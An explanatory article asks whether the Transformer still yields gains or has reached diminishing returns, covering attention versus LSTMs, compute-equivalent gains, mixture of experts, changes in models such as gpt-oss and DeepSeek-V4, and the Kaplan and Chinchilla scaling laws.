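# Does the Transformer keep yielding gains, or do returns diminish once a breakthrough has been refined?

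## What would it mean for the Transformer to stop yielding gains?

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, a neural network design, in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). They built it for machine translation. Nine years later, nearly every leading AI model descends from it, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents.

People disagree about whether the Transformer still yields gains. Some think engineers are refining a mature invention for smaller and smaller improvements, while others think the gains grow as people give it more computing power. Both sides can cite real numbers, partly because they measure different things. "Returns" can mean gain per unit of computing power, per unit of research effort or per year, and one can rise while another falls.

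### How an LSTM and a Transformer process a sentence

A language model predicts each word from the words before it. In the sentence "The letters that my aunt posted from Lisbon last week have arrived," it needs the plural "letters", nine words back, to predict "have" rather than "has". Both the older and the newer design first split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers. They differ in how information from "letters" reaches the point where the model predicts "have".

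Before 2017 the standard tool was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997. It is a recurrent network: it reads one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The summary has two parts, a cell state for longer storage and a hidden state from which the model predicts the next token. At each token the network computes three "gates", lists of numbers between 0 and 1, from the new token and the previous hidden state. The forget gate multiplies the old cell state component by component, so a value near 0 erases a component and a value near 1 keeps it. The input gate scales the new information before the network adds it. The output gate sets how much of the cell state passes into the new hidden state. In symbols, with ⊙ for component-by-component multiplication:

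cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the cell state, h is the hidden state, c̃ is the candidate new information, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The tanh function maps each number to a value between −1 and 1.

If training has set aside one component of the cell state for "plural subject", its forget gate can stay near 1 through the eight words "that my aunt posted from Lisbon last week", and the information survives. According to Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a recurrent network without gates typically loses its memory within about ten steps, while a well-trained LSTM can preserve it over several hundred. But the cell state has a fixed number of components, so everything worth keeping has to fit in them however long the text is.

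A Transformer gives every position direct access to all earlier positions, through an operation called attention, instead of carrying a running summary. The network multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, learned in training, to get three more vectors called the query, the key and the value. Loosely, the query encodes what information would be useful at a position, the key what information the position holds, and the value the content it passes on. To predict "have" from the position of "week", the model takes the dot product of the query at "week" with the key at every position so far, which gives one score per position. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values.

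Suppose only three positions mattered, with scores of 2 for "letters", 1 for "aunt" and 0 for "week". The conversion (the softmax function) raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights come to 67, 24 and 9 percent, so the sum consists mostly of content from "letters". The network adds this sum to what already stood at "week". Information from "letters" makes the trip in a single step, and would do so from 900 words back. For all positions together the operation is

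Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing so large that one weight crowds out all the others.

Each layer runs several attention operations ("heads") side by side, since one set of queries and keys could hardly capture grammar, names and topic at once. After attention, a feed-forward network transforms each position separately. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model adds a position code to each vector. In text prediction, a mask stops each position from attending to later ones, because otherwise the model could copy the answer.

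During training, the complete text is available from the start. An LSTM still needs the hidden state at "last" before it can compute the one at "week", so a text of n tokens takes n sequential steps on any hardware. A Transformer computes the queries, keys and values for all positions at once, as a few large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very well. Because of the mask, one pass through the network produces a valid prediction at every position, and training can correct all of them together. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text. This advantage applies to training; both designs still generate new text one token at a time.

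Attention compares all pairs of positions in a text, so doubling the text's length quadruples the number of comparisons. "Attention Is All You Need" notes that an attention layer still needs less arithmetic than a recurrent one when the text has fewer tokens than each vector has components, which was the normal case in translation.

### Training stages, loss and capability indices

Developers train a leading model in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large amount of text, and an algorithm keeps adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside those matrices) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text. That is often not what a user wants. Given a question, a base model may produce a list of related questions, as Hanada points out. Post-training covers all later training. Developers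 train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and they apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests.

Researchers measure pretraining by the loss, the average error in predicting unseen text. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of ln 8, about 2.08, and a perplexity of 8, which means it does as well as a random guess among eight options. A lower loss is better, and small differences matter more than they seem to. When the loss on a text of n tokens falls by ΔL, the probability the model assigns to the whole text rises by a factor of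 e^(nΔL). A drop of 0.01 therefore makes a thousand-token text about 22,000 times more probable.

The loss has a floor above zero because some text can't be predicted, however skilled the reader, such as the name of the city a stranger's aunt wrote from. The part of the loss above this floor is called the reducible loss. If the floor is 1.9 and a model's loss is 2.5, its reducible loss is 0.6, and halving that brings the total loss down to 2.2. The curve of total loss can therefore flatten even while the reducible loss keeps falling at a steady proportional rate.

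Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. For a standard model, it is usually approximated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, as in *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026). A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²² operations.

Loss is not very informative about a model after post-training, and users care about tasks anyway. Individual benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, stop being useful for tracking progress once models reach the top scores, which tends to happen within one to three years, according to the research group Epoch AI. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat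 different exams. A statistical model uses the overlaps in which AIs were tested on which benchmarks to estimate each AI's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* is a simpler sum of nine evaluations with fixed weights, for instance 10 percent for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions.

No index has a natural unit. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test and intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the statistical model determines which steps count as equal, much as it does with IQ, so a curve that flattens on one index may be straight on another. Anyone who claims to see diminishing returns on such a chart is also assuming that equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability.

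### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

One meaning is that adding compute improves the model less and less when the design, data and training method stay fixed. A weak form of this claim is hardly controversial, because the millionth chip adds less than the first. A stronger form is that each *doubling* of compute improves the model less than the doubling before it.

Diminishing returns can also mean that research becomes less productive. Research productivity is the rate of improvement divided by the effort spent on it. If ten people could once find an improvement of a given size in a year and it now takes a hundred, productivity has fallen to a tenth.

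The last is how much the best models improve from one year to the next. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses one measure of this, the slope of the top index score over time.

A hypothetical laboratory shows how these can differ. It starts with one unit of compute. With its original design, every tenfold increase in compute adds ten points on some index. Its researchers add five points a year through better methods, but the lab has to double its research staff each year to keep that up.

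| Year | Compute at year's end | Points from compute | Researchers | Points from research | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 200 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 5 | 15 |

Between the first year and the third, the gain per added unit of compute falls a hundredfold, from about 1.1 points to 0.011, and the gain per researcher falls to a quarter of what it was. Progress per year stays the same because compute and the number of researchers grow as fast as the gain from each shrinks.

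Suppose the inputs stop growing in year four. The lab adds another 900 units of compute, the same as in year three, and keeps its 400 researchers, whose productivity halves again. Compute then brings 2.8 points and research 2.5, so the year's gain drops from 15 to about 5, even though nothing has happened to the technology. The lab could instead have sped up in year four by increasing its compute a hundredfold, even with returns per unit lower than ever.

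Growing inputs describe the real industry fairly well. Training compute for notable frontier models has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). The split between a compute column and a research column is less realistic, because some improvements are worth more at larger scale, so their contribution depends on both.

### Compute-equivalent gain

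To compare improvements in method, researchers translate them into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one:

- The old method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 6 × 10²¹ operations.
- The new method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 2 × 10²¹ operations, so the gain is 3.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate such figures from published results. The method is to find a smaller model with the improvement that outperforms a larger model without it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's then gives a lower bound on the gain. Multiplying a lab's actual compute by the gain gives its "effective compute", the amount it would have needed with the old method.

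A single number can describe the gain only if the gain is the same at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. If f is constant, the improvement shifts the whole curve of performance against compute sideways. If f rises with C, the curve gets steeper, and the improvement is scale-dependent. It might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 in a small experiment and 300 in a large training run.

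Measured progress in algorithms therefore depends on the baseline. A company that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and has since changed only the amount of compute it uses could appear to have made rapid algorithmic progress or none. If the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, the company's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM rises every year as it adds compute, while its gain over its own 2018 method stays at exactly one. Gundlach and colleagues make this point in general terms, and it is a large part of why estimates in this field are so hard to compare.

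### Refinement or foundational change?

The dispute over the Transformer is also about what should count as a new invention. The simplest test is whether a change replaces a design's central operation. If it does, the change is foundational. If it improves the design but keeps that operation, it is a refinement. The central operation of an LSTM is the step-by-step update of a stored state, and that of a Transformer is attention, so the move between them was foundational. A new way of encoding word positions is a refinement. The test ignores importance, so a replacement that gained nothing would still count as foundational.

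A test by effect measures how large the compute-equivalent gain is and whether it grows with scale. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's lead over the LSTM widens with compute, while the later components they removed from a modern Transformer made little difference to how it scales. Effect surely matters most for forecasting, but it is expensive to measure, and the verdict can change with the baseline and the range of compute the budget allows.

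One can also ask whether the change needed a new idea. Even the Transformer is a doubtful case, because translation researchers already used attention alongside recurrent networks, as Vaswani and colleagues acknowledge. The Transformer removed the recurrence and kept the attention.

The results of these tests differ most clearly for mixture of experts. A standard Transformer layer sends every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many such networks, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many parameters but use only a fraction of them for each token. Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 17.5 billion parameters and uses 0.85 billion per token.

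Mixture of experts is structurally a refinement, since it keeps attention and changes only the feed-forward block. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models to compare it with "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. Their measure, efficiency leverage, is the same as the compute-equivalent gain, and it rose with training compute for every mixture-of-experts design they tried. Their fitted formula predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² operations. To check this, they trained Ling-mini-beta, a mixture-of-experts model, and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta reached a lower loss and did slightly better on other tests, with less than a seventh of the compute. That looks like a scale-dependent improvement, so judged by its effect, mixture of experts would belong in the same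 class as the Transformer itself.

Other work points the other way. Clark and colleagues reported in 2022 that the benefit of routing shrinks as models grow, a finding that later studies have refined (*Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, 2026). In *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026) showed theoretically that error falls at the same rate as in a dense network when only the active parameters are counted. Extra experts would then mainly shift the error curve sideways. His bounds describe the worst case, though, and he allows that gains could be larger in practice, when experts specialise. The experiments by Tian and colleagues are more direct evidence, but nearly all of them used at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, and above that level the result rests on a single pair of models.

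Mixture of experts dates back to 1991, long before the Transformer. In January 2017, five months before the Transformer appeared, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues turned the idea into a practical way to build very large language models in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*. They placed a layer of experts between two LSTM layers and added a router that activates only a handful of experts, chosen afresh at every position. With 4,096 experts, four of them active at a time, their model reached a perplexity 24 percent lower than models using a similar amount of computation. Noam Shazeer, the lead author, went on to co-invent the Transformer.

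Writers can therefore cite mixture of experts as evidence either that the field has only refined the Transformer or that large new gains keep coming. The structural test at least gives the same result at every scale and against every baseline. The size of the effect is better treated as a separate question, with its own evidence.

### The competing answers

Five answers to the question of the Transformer's returns are in circulation, and some of them can be true together.

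- The Transformer was the breakthrough, and everything since has been refinement that yields less and less for the effort.
- The Transformer's advantage grows with compute, so most later progress is the rising payoff of one old invention.
- Progress comes from a long series of modest improvements in method, none of them decisive, which multiply into a large total.
- Better training data did most of the work, and the architecture has mattered little since 2017.
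- Fundamental innovation never stopped but moved elsewhere, above all into reinforcement learning and models that reason at length before they answer.

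## How much of the 2017 design remains in today's models?

All five answers depend partly on how much engineers have changed the design since 2017. The original Transformer was a stack of blocks, each built mainly from attention and a feed-forward network. The leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, whose trained parameters anyone can download, still stack blocks of this kind, but engineers have altered nearly every component inside them.

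### gpt-oss compared with the original

OpenAI keeps the designs of its main models private, but in August 2025 it released two open-weight models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI built them. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. The table compares it with the base model of Vaswani and colleagues.

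| Component | Transformer, 2017 | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | Main benefit of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Encoder and decoder, 6 layers each | Decoder only, 36 layers | Simpler for continuing text |
| Residual connection | Adds each sublayer's output to its input | Same | – |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, after each sublayer | RMSNorm, before each sublayer | Steadier training |
| Position code | Sines and cosines added to the input | Rotary, inside attention | Longer texts |
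| Attention heads | 8, each with its own keys and values | 64, sharing 8 sets of keys and values | Less memory |
| Attention range | All permitted positions | Every other layer covers only 128 tokens | Less memory and compute |
| Feed-forward activation | ReLU | SwiGLU | Slightly better results |
| Feed-forward network | One per layer | 128 experts per layer, 4 used per token | Less compute |

The layout changed because the task changed. Translation uses an encoder to process the source sentence and a decoder to write the new one, but a model that only continues a text can use a single stack. The split has recently returned in a new form. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a 40-layer language model with 20 encoder layers and 20 decoder layers.

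### Normalisation

Attention and the feed-forward network are the block's two sublayers. Each adds its output to the vector it received, which is the residual connection. Over many layers these additions can make the numbers drift in size, so the model also rescales them. Vaswani and colleagues rescaled after the addition. OpenAI, like nearly everyone now, rescales the sublayer's input instead:

2017: x ← LayerNorm(x + F(x))

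gpt-oss: x ← x + F(RMSNorm(x))

Here x is the vector at one position and F is the sublayer. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square, so it takes slightly less computation.

The old order made training unstable at the start. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) proves that in a freshly initialised network of the 2017 type, the gradients near the output are large. The training algorithm computes its adjustments from these slopes, so large gradients can make the adjustments too large. Engineers therefore began with a warm-up, in which the size of the adjustments rises slowly from near zero. With normalisation moved inside, the initial gradients are smaller, and the model can train without a warm-up, in much less time.

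*A Survey of Transformers* (2021) reports that the old order often makes training diverge but usually gives better results when training converges. By changing the order, engineers gave up a little quality for more reliable training.

### Position codes

Vaswani and colleagues hoped that their sines and cosines would let the model learn to attend by relative position, such as "eight words back", and perhaps handle texts longer than those in training. Rotary position embedding builds relative position into the arithmetic. It groups the components of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the query arrow starts at angle a and the key arrow at angle b, the pair contributes

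|q| |k| cos(a − b + (m − n)θ)

to the attention score, where m and n are the two positions and θ is the turn per position. Only the distance m − n matters. "Letters" and "week" are eight words apart in the earlier example, and the same two vectors would give the same score 5,000 words further into a text. OpenAI also used YaRN, a method that slows some of the rotations so that long distances produce familiar angles, to reach texts of 131,072 tokens.

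Alibaba's Qwen team tried leaving the position code out of the attention layers. They report in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that this made little difference in pretraining, but after post-training, the model without the code was much more likely to generate text endlessly. Most layers in that model are recurrent and encode word order anyway, so leaving out the code might harm a pure Transformer more.

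### Feed-forward networks

The feed-forward network of 2017 multiplied its input by one matrix, set negative results to zero (the ReLU function) and multiplied by another matrix. Noam Shazeer proposed a replacement called SwiGLU in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). Leaving out constant terms, the two are

2017: FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁) W₂

SwiGLU: FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊙ xV) W₂

Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with z. The network now computes two versions of its input and multiplies them component by component, so that one gates the other, much as in an LSTM. This design works slightly better, but nobody quite knows why. Shazeer credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

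Mixture of experts changed the block's proportions far more. Attention held a third of the parameters in an encoder layer of the 2017 base model, but it holds less than 1 percent of all parameters in gpt-oss-120b, where the experts hold 98 percent. The router picks only four of 128 experts for each token, so a token uses about 3.6 billion of the experts' 115 billion parameters. This saves far more compute than any other change in the table.

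A mixture-of-experts model needs a lot of memory because all the experts have to be available. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b would need about 234 gigabytes. OpenAI stores the expert parameters at 4.25 bits each, so the whole model fits on one graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes.

### Attention that stores less

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The cache grows with the text. In the 2017 design, every attention head has its own keys and values. If gpt-oss-120b had kept that design, with 64 heads of size 64 in each of 36 layers and two bytes per number, the cache for one text of 131,072 tokens would take up 77 gigabytes, nearly all of a GPU's memory, before loading any of the model.

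Engineers have found several ways to shrink this.

- Multi-query attention gives all heads in a layer one shared set of keys and values.
- Grouped-query attention gives one set to each group of heads. The eight groups in gpt-oss cut the cache to an eighth.
- Window attention covers only the most recent tokens. Half the layers of gpt-oss use a window of 128 tokens, which brings the cache down to 4.8 gigabytes.
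- Latent attention stores one short compressed vector per token, from which the model recovers the keys and values of all heads.
- Sparse attention selects a limited number of earlier tokens for each query. This mainly saves compute.

Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested restricting attention to nearby positions in very long texts, but left this for future work. Many of these parts can be combined freely. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model with latent attention in every layer, an attention window in three out of four layers, and 384 experts.

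In a smaller change, OpenAI added a learned term to the softmax denominator. Without it, attention weights add up to one, so a head has to draw on something even when no earlier token is relevant. If the term has a score of 3, the weights of 67, 24 and 9 percent in the earlier example fall to 24, 9 and 3 percent, and the head contributes much less.

### DeepSeek-V4

Chinese laboratories have taken the block further from the original. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), by the company DeepSeek, describes one of that year's leading open-weight models. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them per token, and accepts texts of a million tokens. Each of its 61 layers has 384 experts, six of which are active for a given token, plus one that is always active. DeepSeek says the models in the series "retain the Transformer" architecture.

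The attention is much more elaborate than in gpt-oss, and most layers alternate between two kinds of it. In compressed sparse attention, the model merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one, and a small scoring component selects the 1,024 most relevant merged entries for each query. In heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the merged entries. A million tokens become 250,000 entries in the first kind of layer and fewer than 8,000 in the second. Both kinds also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Eight words later, the word "letters" would still have its own entry, but 900 words later it would share one with its neighbours.

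DeepSeek puts the resulting cache at about 2 percent of the size of a common grouped-query design's cache. In a 61-layer model, the grouped-query cache would need roughly 250 gigabytes for a million tokens, and the smaller cache would need about 5.

DeepSeek changed even the residual connection. A standard Transformer carries one vector per position from layer to layer, while DeepSeek-V4 carries four in parallel and mixes them at each layer. An earlier version, hyper-connections, often made training numerically unstable in deep stacks. DeepSeek therefore requires the mixing matrix to have non-negative entries, with each row and column adding up to one, so that the mixing cannot amplify the signal however many layers there are.

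Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, compared eleven high-performing open-weight models as of September 2026 and found no convergence on one type of attention. K2-Horizon, one of these models, still uses plain grouped-query attention in every layer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that it was the best or second-best open-weight model on most coding and agentic benchmarks at its release. Tan and colleagues stress that many things besides attention affect such scores. Still, a model can evidently reach the open-weight frontier without the new attention designs, and the clearest reason to adopt them is to reduce the computing resources needed for long texts.

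### Most proposed changes brought little

Researchers have proposed far more modifications to the Transformer than anyone uses. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested more than 40 of them on a Transformer with 223 million parameters, keeping the training settings fixed. They measured pretraining loss and performance on language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. The exceptions included SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture of experts, all of which are in gpt-oss, so the test was a rather good guide to what would last. They didn't test normalising before the sublayer because every implementation at the time already did it.

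To check whether poor reimplementation had produced this result, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review their code. All six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at the Chinese company Tencent, testing 19 mostly newer modifications on models of 1.2 billion parameters. Their baseline already included earlier successful changes: rotary positions, SwiGLU, RMSNorm and grouped-query attention. Six modifications beat this baseline by more than the normal variation between runs. Two still did after a strict correction for the number of comparisons, and one of those, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

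Their results at 3 billion parameters are more encouraging than the title suggests. Seven promising modifications completed training at that size, and all of them beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points on average across 12 tests. However, there was only one baseline run, and if it scored unusually low by chance, all seven modifications would look better than they are.

The outcome also depends on who does the testing. Attention residuals, which let each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones, lowered the score by six points in the Tencent study. The Qwen team, using a different codebase and training recipe, found that the full version reduced the loss from 1.789 to 1.762. Narang and colleagues had suspected a similar effect. Most of the changes that helped in their tests were either minor or had been invented in the codebase they were using.

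### Why refinements matter for large training runs

Both studies measured whether a modification improves a small model in a run that already works. The training texts, 512 tokens long in 2021 and 1,024 in 2026, were too short for the KV cache to be a problem. A change that saves memory or prevents a rare crash would look useless in such a test, but it could determine whether a large run is possible.

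The compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness. If the old and new methods do equally well in a small experiment, the gain is one. If the old method fails at a larger size, the gain at that size has no finite value, because no amount of extra compute would make the old method match the new one.

HybridNorm normalises before attention but after the feed-forward network, which partly restores the 2017 order. It was among the best modifications Zhao and colleagues tested in a 24-layer model, but with 28 wider layers, training broke down in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The researchers acknowledge that different training settings might rescue the methods that failed.

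While DeepSeek was training V4, the loss repeatedly jumped. Returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only for a while. The engineers traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. One remedy was to cap the values inside SwiGLU. The other was to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters. This adds about 20 percent to running time, so the system uses it only temporarily after a jump. DeepSeek cannot fully explain why either remedy works.

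The Qwen team now tests for stability before the full-scale run. They train moderate-sized models at four times the best learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each adjustment) to provoke failures that would otherwise appear only in large runs. The previous generation's design had frequent jumps in loss in this test, while the new one stayed stable. The full-scale run then finished without any jumps. Stability is very valuable in a run as large as that of gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million GPU-hours, even if the final loss doesn't improve.

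Memory savings have a similar indirect effect. Models that reason at length before they answer produce very long texts, and DeepSeek argues that the resources ordinary attention requires limit how long this reasoning can get. A smaller cache adds little to a base model's ability, but it lets developers benefit from longer reasoning. Counting only the compute saved in pretraining therefore underrates much of the work done on the Transformer block since 2017.

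### What closed laboratories disclose

The evidence so far comes from open-weight models, and even their developers disclose only some details. OpenAI gives the exact number of attention heads and experts in gpt-oss but describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens", with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

Closed laboratories publish much less about their flagship models. In November 2026, OpenAI released a record of its base models' losses, up to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka welcomed this "rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), but wished for a version of the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Outsiders can see that the models improved, but not how much of the improvement came from changes to the Transformer block. The gpt-oss models are the best public clue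 to OpenAI's architecture, though the company may well have left its most valuable changes out of them.

### Is it still the same architecture?

gpt-oss is a refined Transformer by the structural test, because it still scores queries against keys and takes a weighted sum of values, as the 2017 model did. DeepSeek-V4 also passes, even though many of its keys and values stand for groups of tokens. The description fits less well for five of the eleven models that Tan and colleagues compared, including Kimi K3 and three from the Qwen3.8 series. These five use recurrence instead of attention in about three-quarters of their layers, though all eleven models use at least some attention.

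Apart from mixture of experts, little in today's Transformer block seems to change how the model scales. The practical difference from the 2017 design therefore depends almost entirely on whether the advantage of experts grows with compute. If it does, a 2026 model differs substantially from a dense Transformer.

The case for calling today's models "the same architecture" is strongest if only changes that needed a new idea count as departures. Mixture of experts and gating are both older than the Transformer, and "Attention Is All You Need" itself suggested restricted attention in 2017. DeepSeek's learned selection among compressed tokens and its constrained residual streams are more plausibly new. The first mainly reduces the computation needed for long texts, and the second mainly makes deep networks trainable.

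## What does more computing power buy when the design stays the same?

Since most changes to the Transformer block don't change how it scales, whether the Transformer keeps yielding gains depends largely on how a fixed design improves with more compute. Researchers study this by training many small models and fitting formulas, called scaling laws, to their losses. The general form of these formulas has held up well since 2020, but the numbers in them have changed several times, and those numbers greatly affect how fast returns seem to diminish.

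### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, mostly at OpenAI. They found that the loss follows a power law in training compute C, which means that multiplying the compute by some factor always multiplies the loss by the same smaller factor:

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The network's shape mattered little. With a similar number of parameters, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers.

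Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models. Their results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In the following years, OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on about 300 billion tokens each.

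Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion at DeepMind after training more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters. They described the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss of the trained model.
- E is the floor, which should equal the entropy (inherent unpredictability) of the text.
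- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. A sets the size of this term, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, with B and β in the same roles.

The constants they published fitted their own data poorly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the paper, partly by converting the colour of each dot back into a loss, and repeated the fit. One clue that something had gone wrong was the tiny margin of error in the original, which would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original team later confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. Rounding the exponents for publication made the fit worse still. The corrected formula is

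L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

### How to split a compute budget

With a fixed budget, making the model 1 percent larger means using about 1 percent less text. The larger model reduces the size term by about α percent of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by about β percent of its value. At the best split, these two effects cancel:

α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) gives the best model size and amount of text for any budget:

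N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, both powers are close to one half. Ten times the compute should then pay for a model about 3.2 times larger, trained on about 3.2 times as much text.

Gopher's budget was 5.76 × 10²³ operations. For that amount, the corrected formula gives 72 billion parameters and 1.33 trillion tokens, or about 18 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues reached nearly the same answer with other methods and tested it by training a model called Chinchilla. Its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the field's rule of thumb. Putting both models into the corrected formula shows what was wrong with Gopher (figures rounded):

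| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.182 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.157 |

Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test with about the same training compute, and because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run. Gundlach and colleagues count this change in the balance between parameters and training text as an algorithmic improvement.

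### Why the two laws disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is computing power, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated about C^0.50. Kaplan's learning-rate schedule (how the learning rate changes during a run) turned out to be a minor factor in the difference, though Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed it.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues had left embeddings, the table that turns tokens into vectors, out of their parameter counts. Embeddings are a small share of a large model's parameters but about half of those in a model with 20 million. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models as small as Kaplan's and counted their parameters in Kaplan's way. They got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the 0.73 they were trying to explain.

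Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older experiment and corrected its faults one at a time, in over 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

| Setup | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer's computation | 0.71 |
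| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate schedule to the length of the run | 0.57 |
| Tune settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The starting value is well above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had already adjusted their raw result of 0.88 downwards. All these faults do less harm as models grow, which tilts the fitted line in a scaling study. The error then grows as researchers extend the line to larger budgets.

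### How reliable is the rule of 20 tokens?

The rule is robust to some errors. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper were ambiguous by up to 15 percent. They repeated the analysis with three different counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 each time.

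Moderate mistakes in the split also waste fairly little of the budget. A common way to find the best split is to train models of several sizes on the same budget and fit a parabola to their losses. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed that this can give the wrong answer even with perfect data, because the true curve isn't a parabola. With the published data for Llama 3, Meta's family of models, the method recommended about 60 percent too many tokens. They estimate that following this recommendation would waste only 6.5 percent of the training budget, or about 1.4 million dollars, because the loss changes slowly around the best split.

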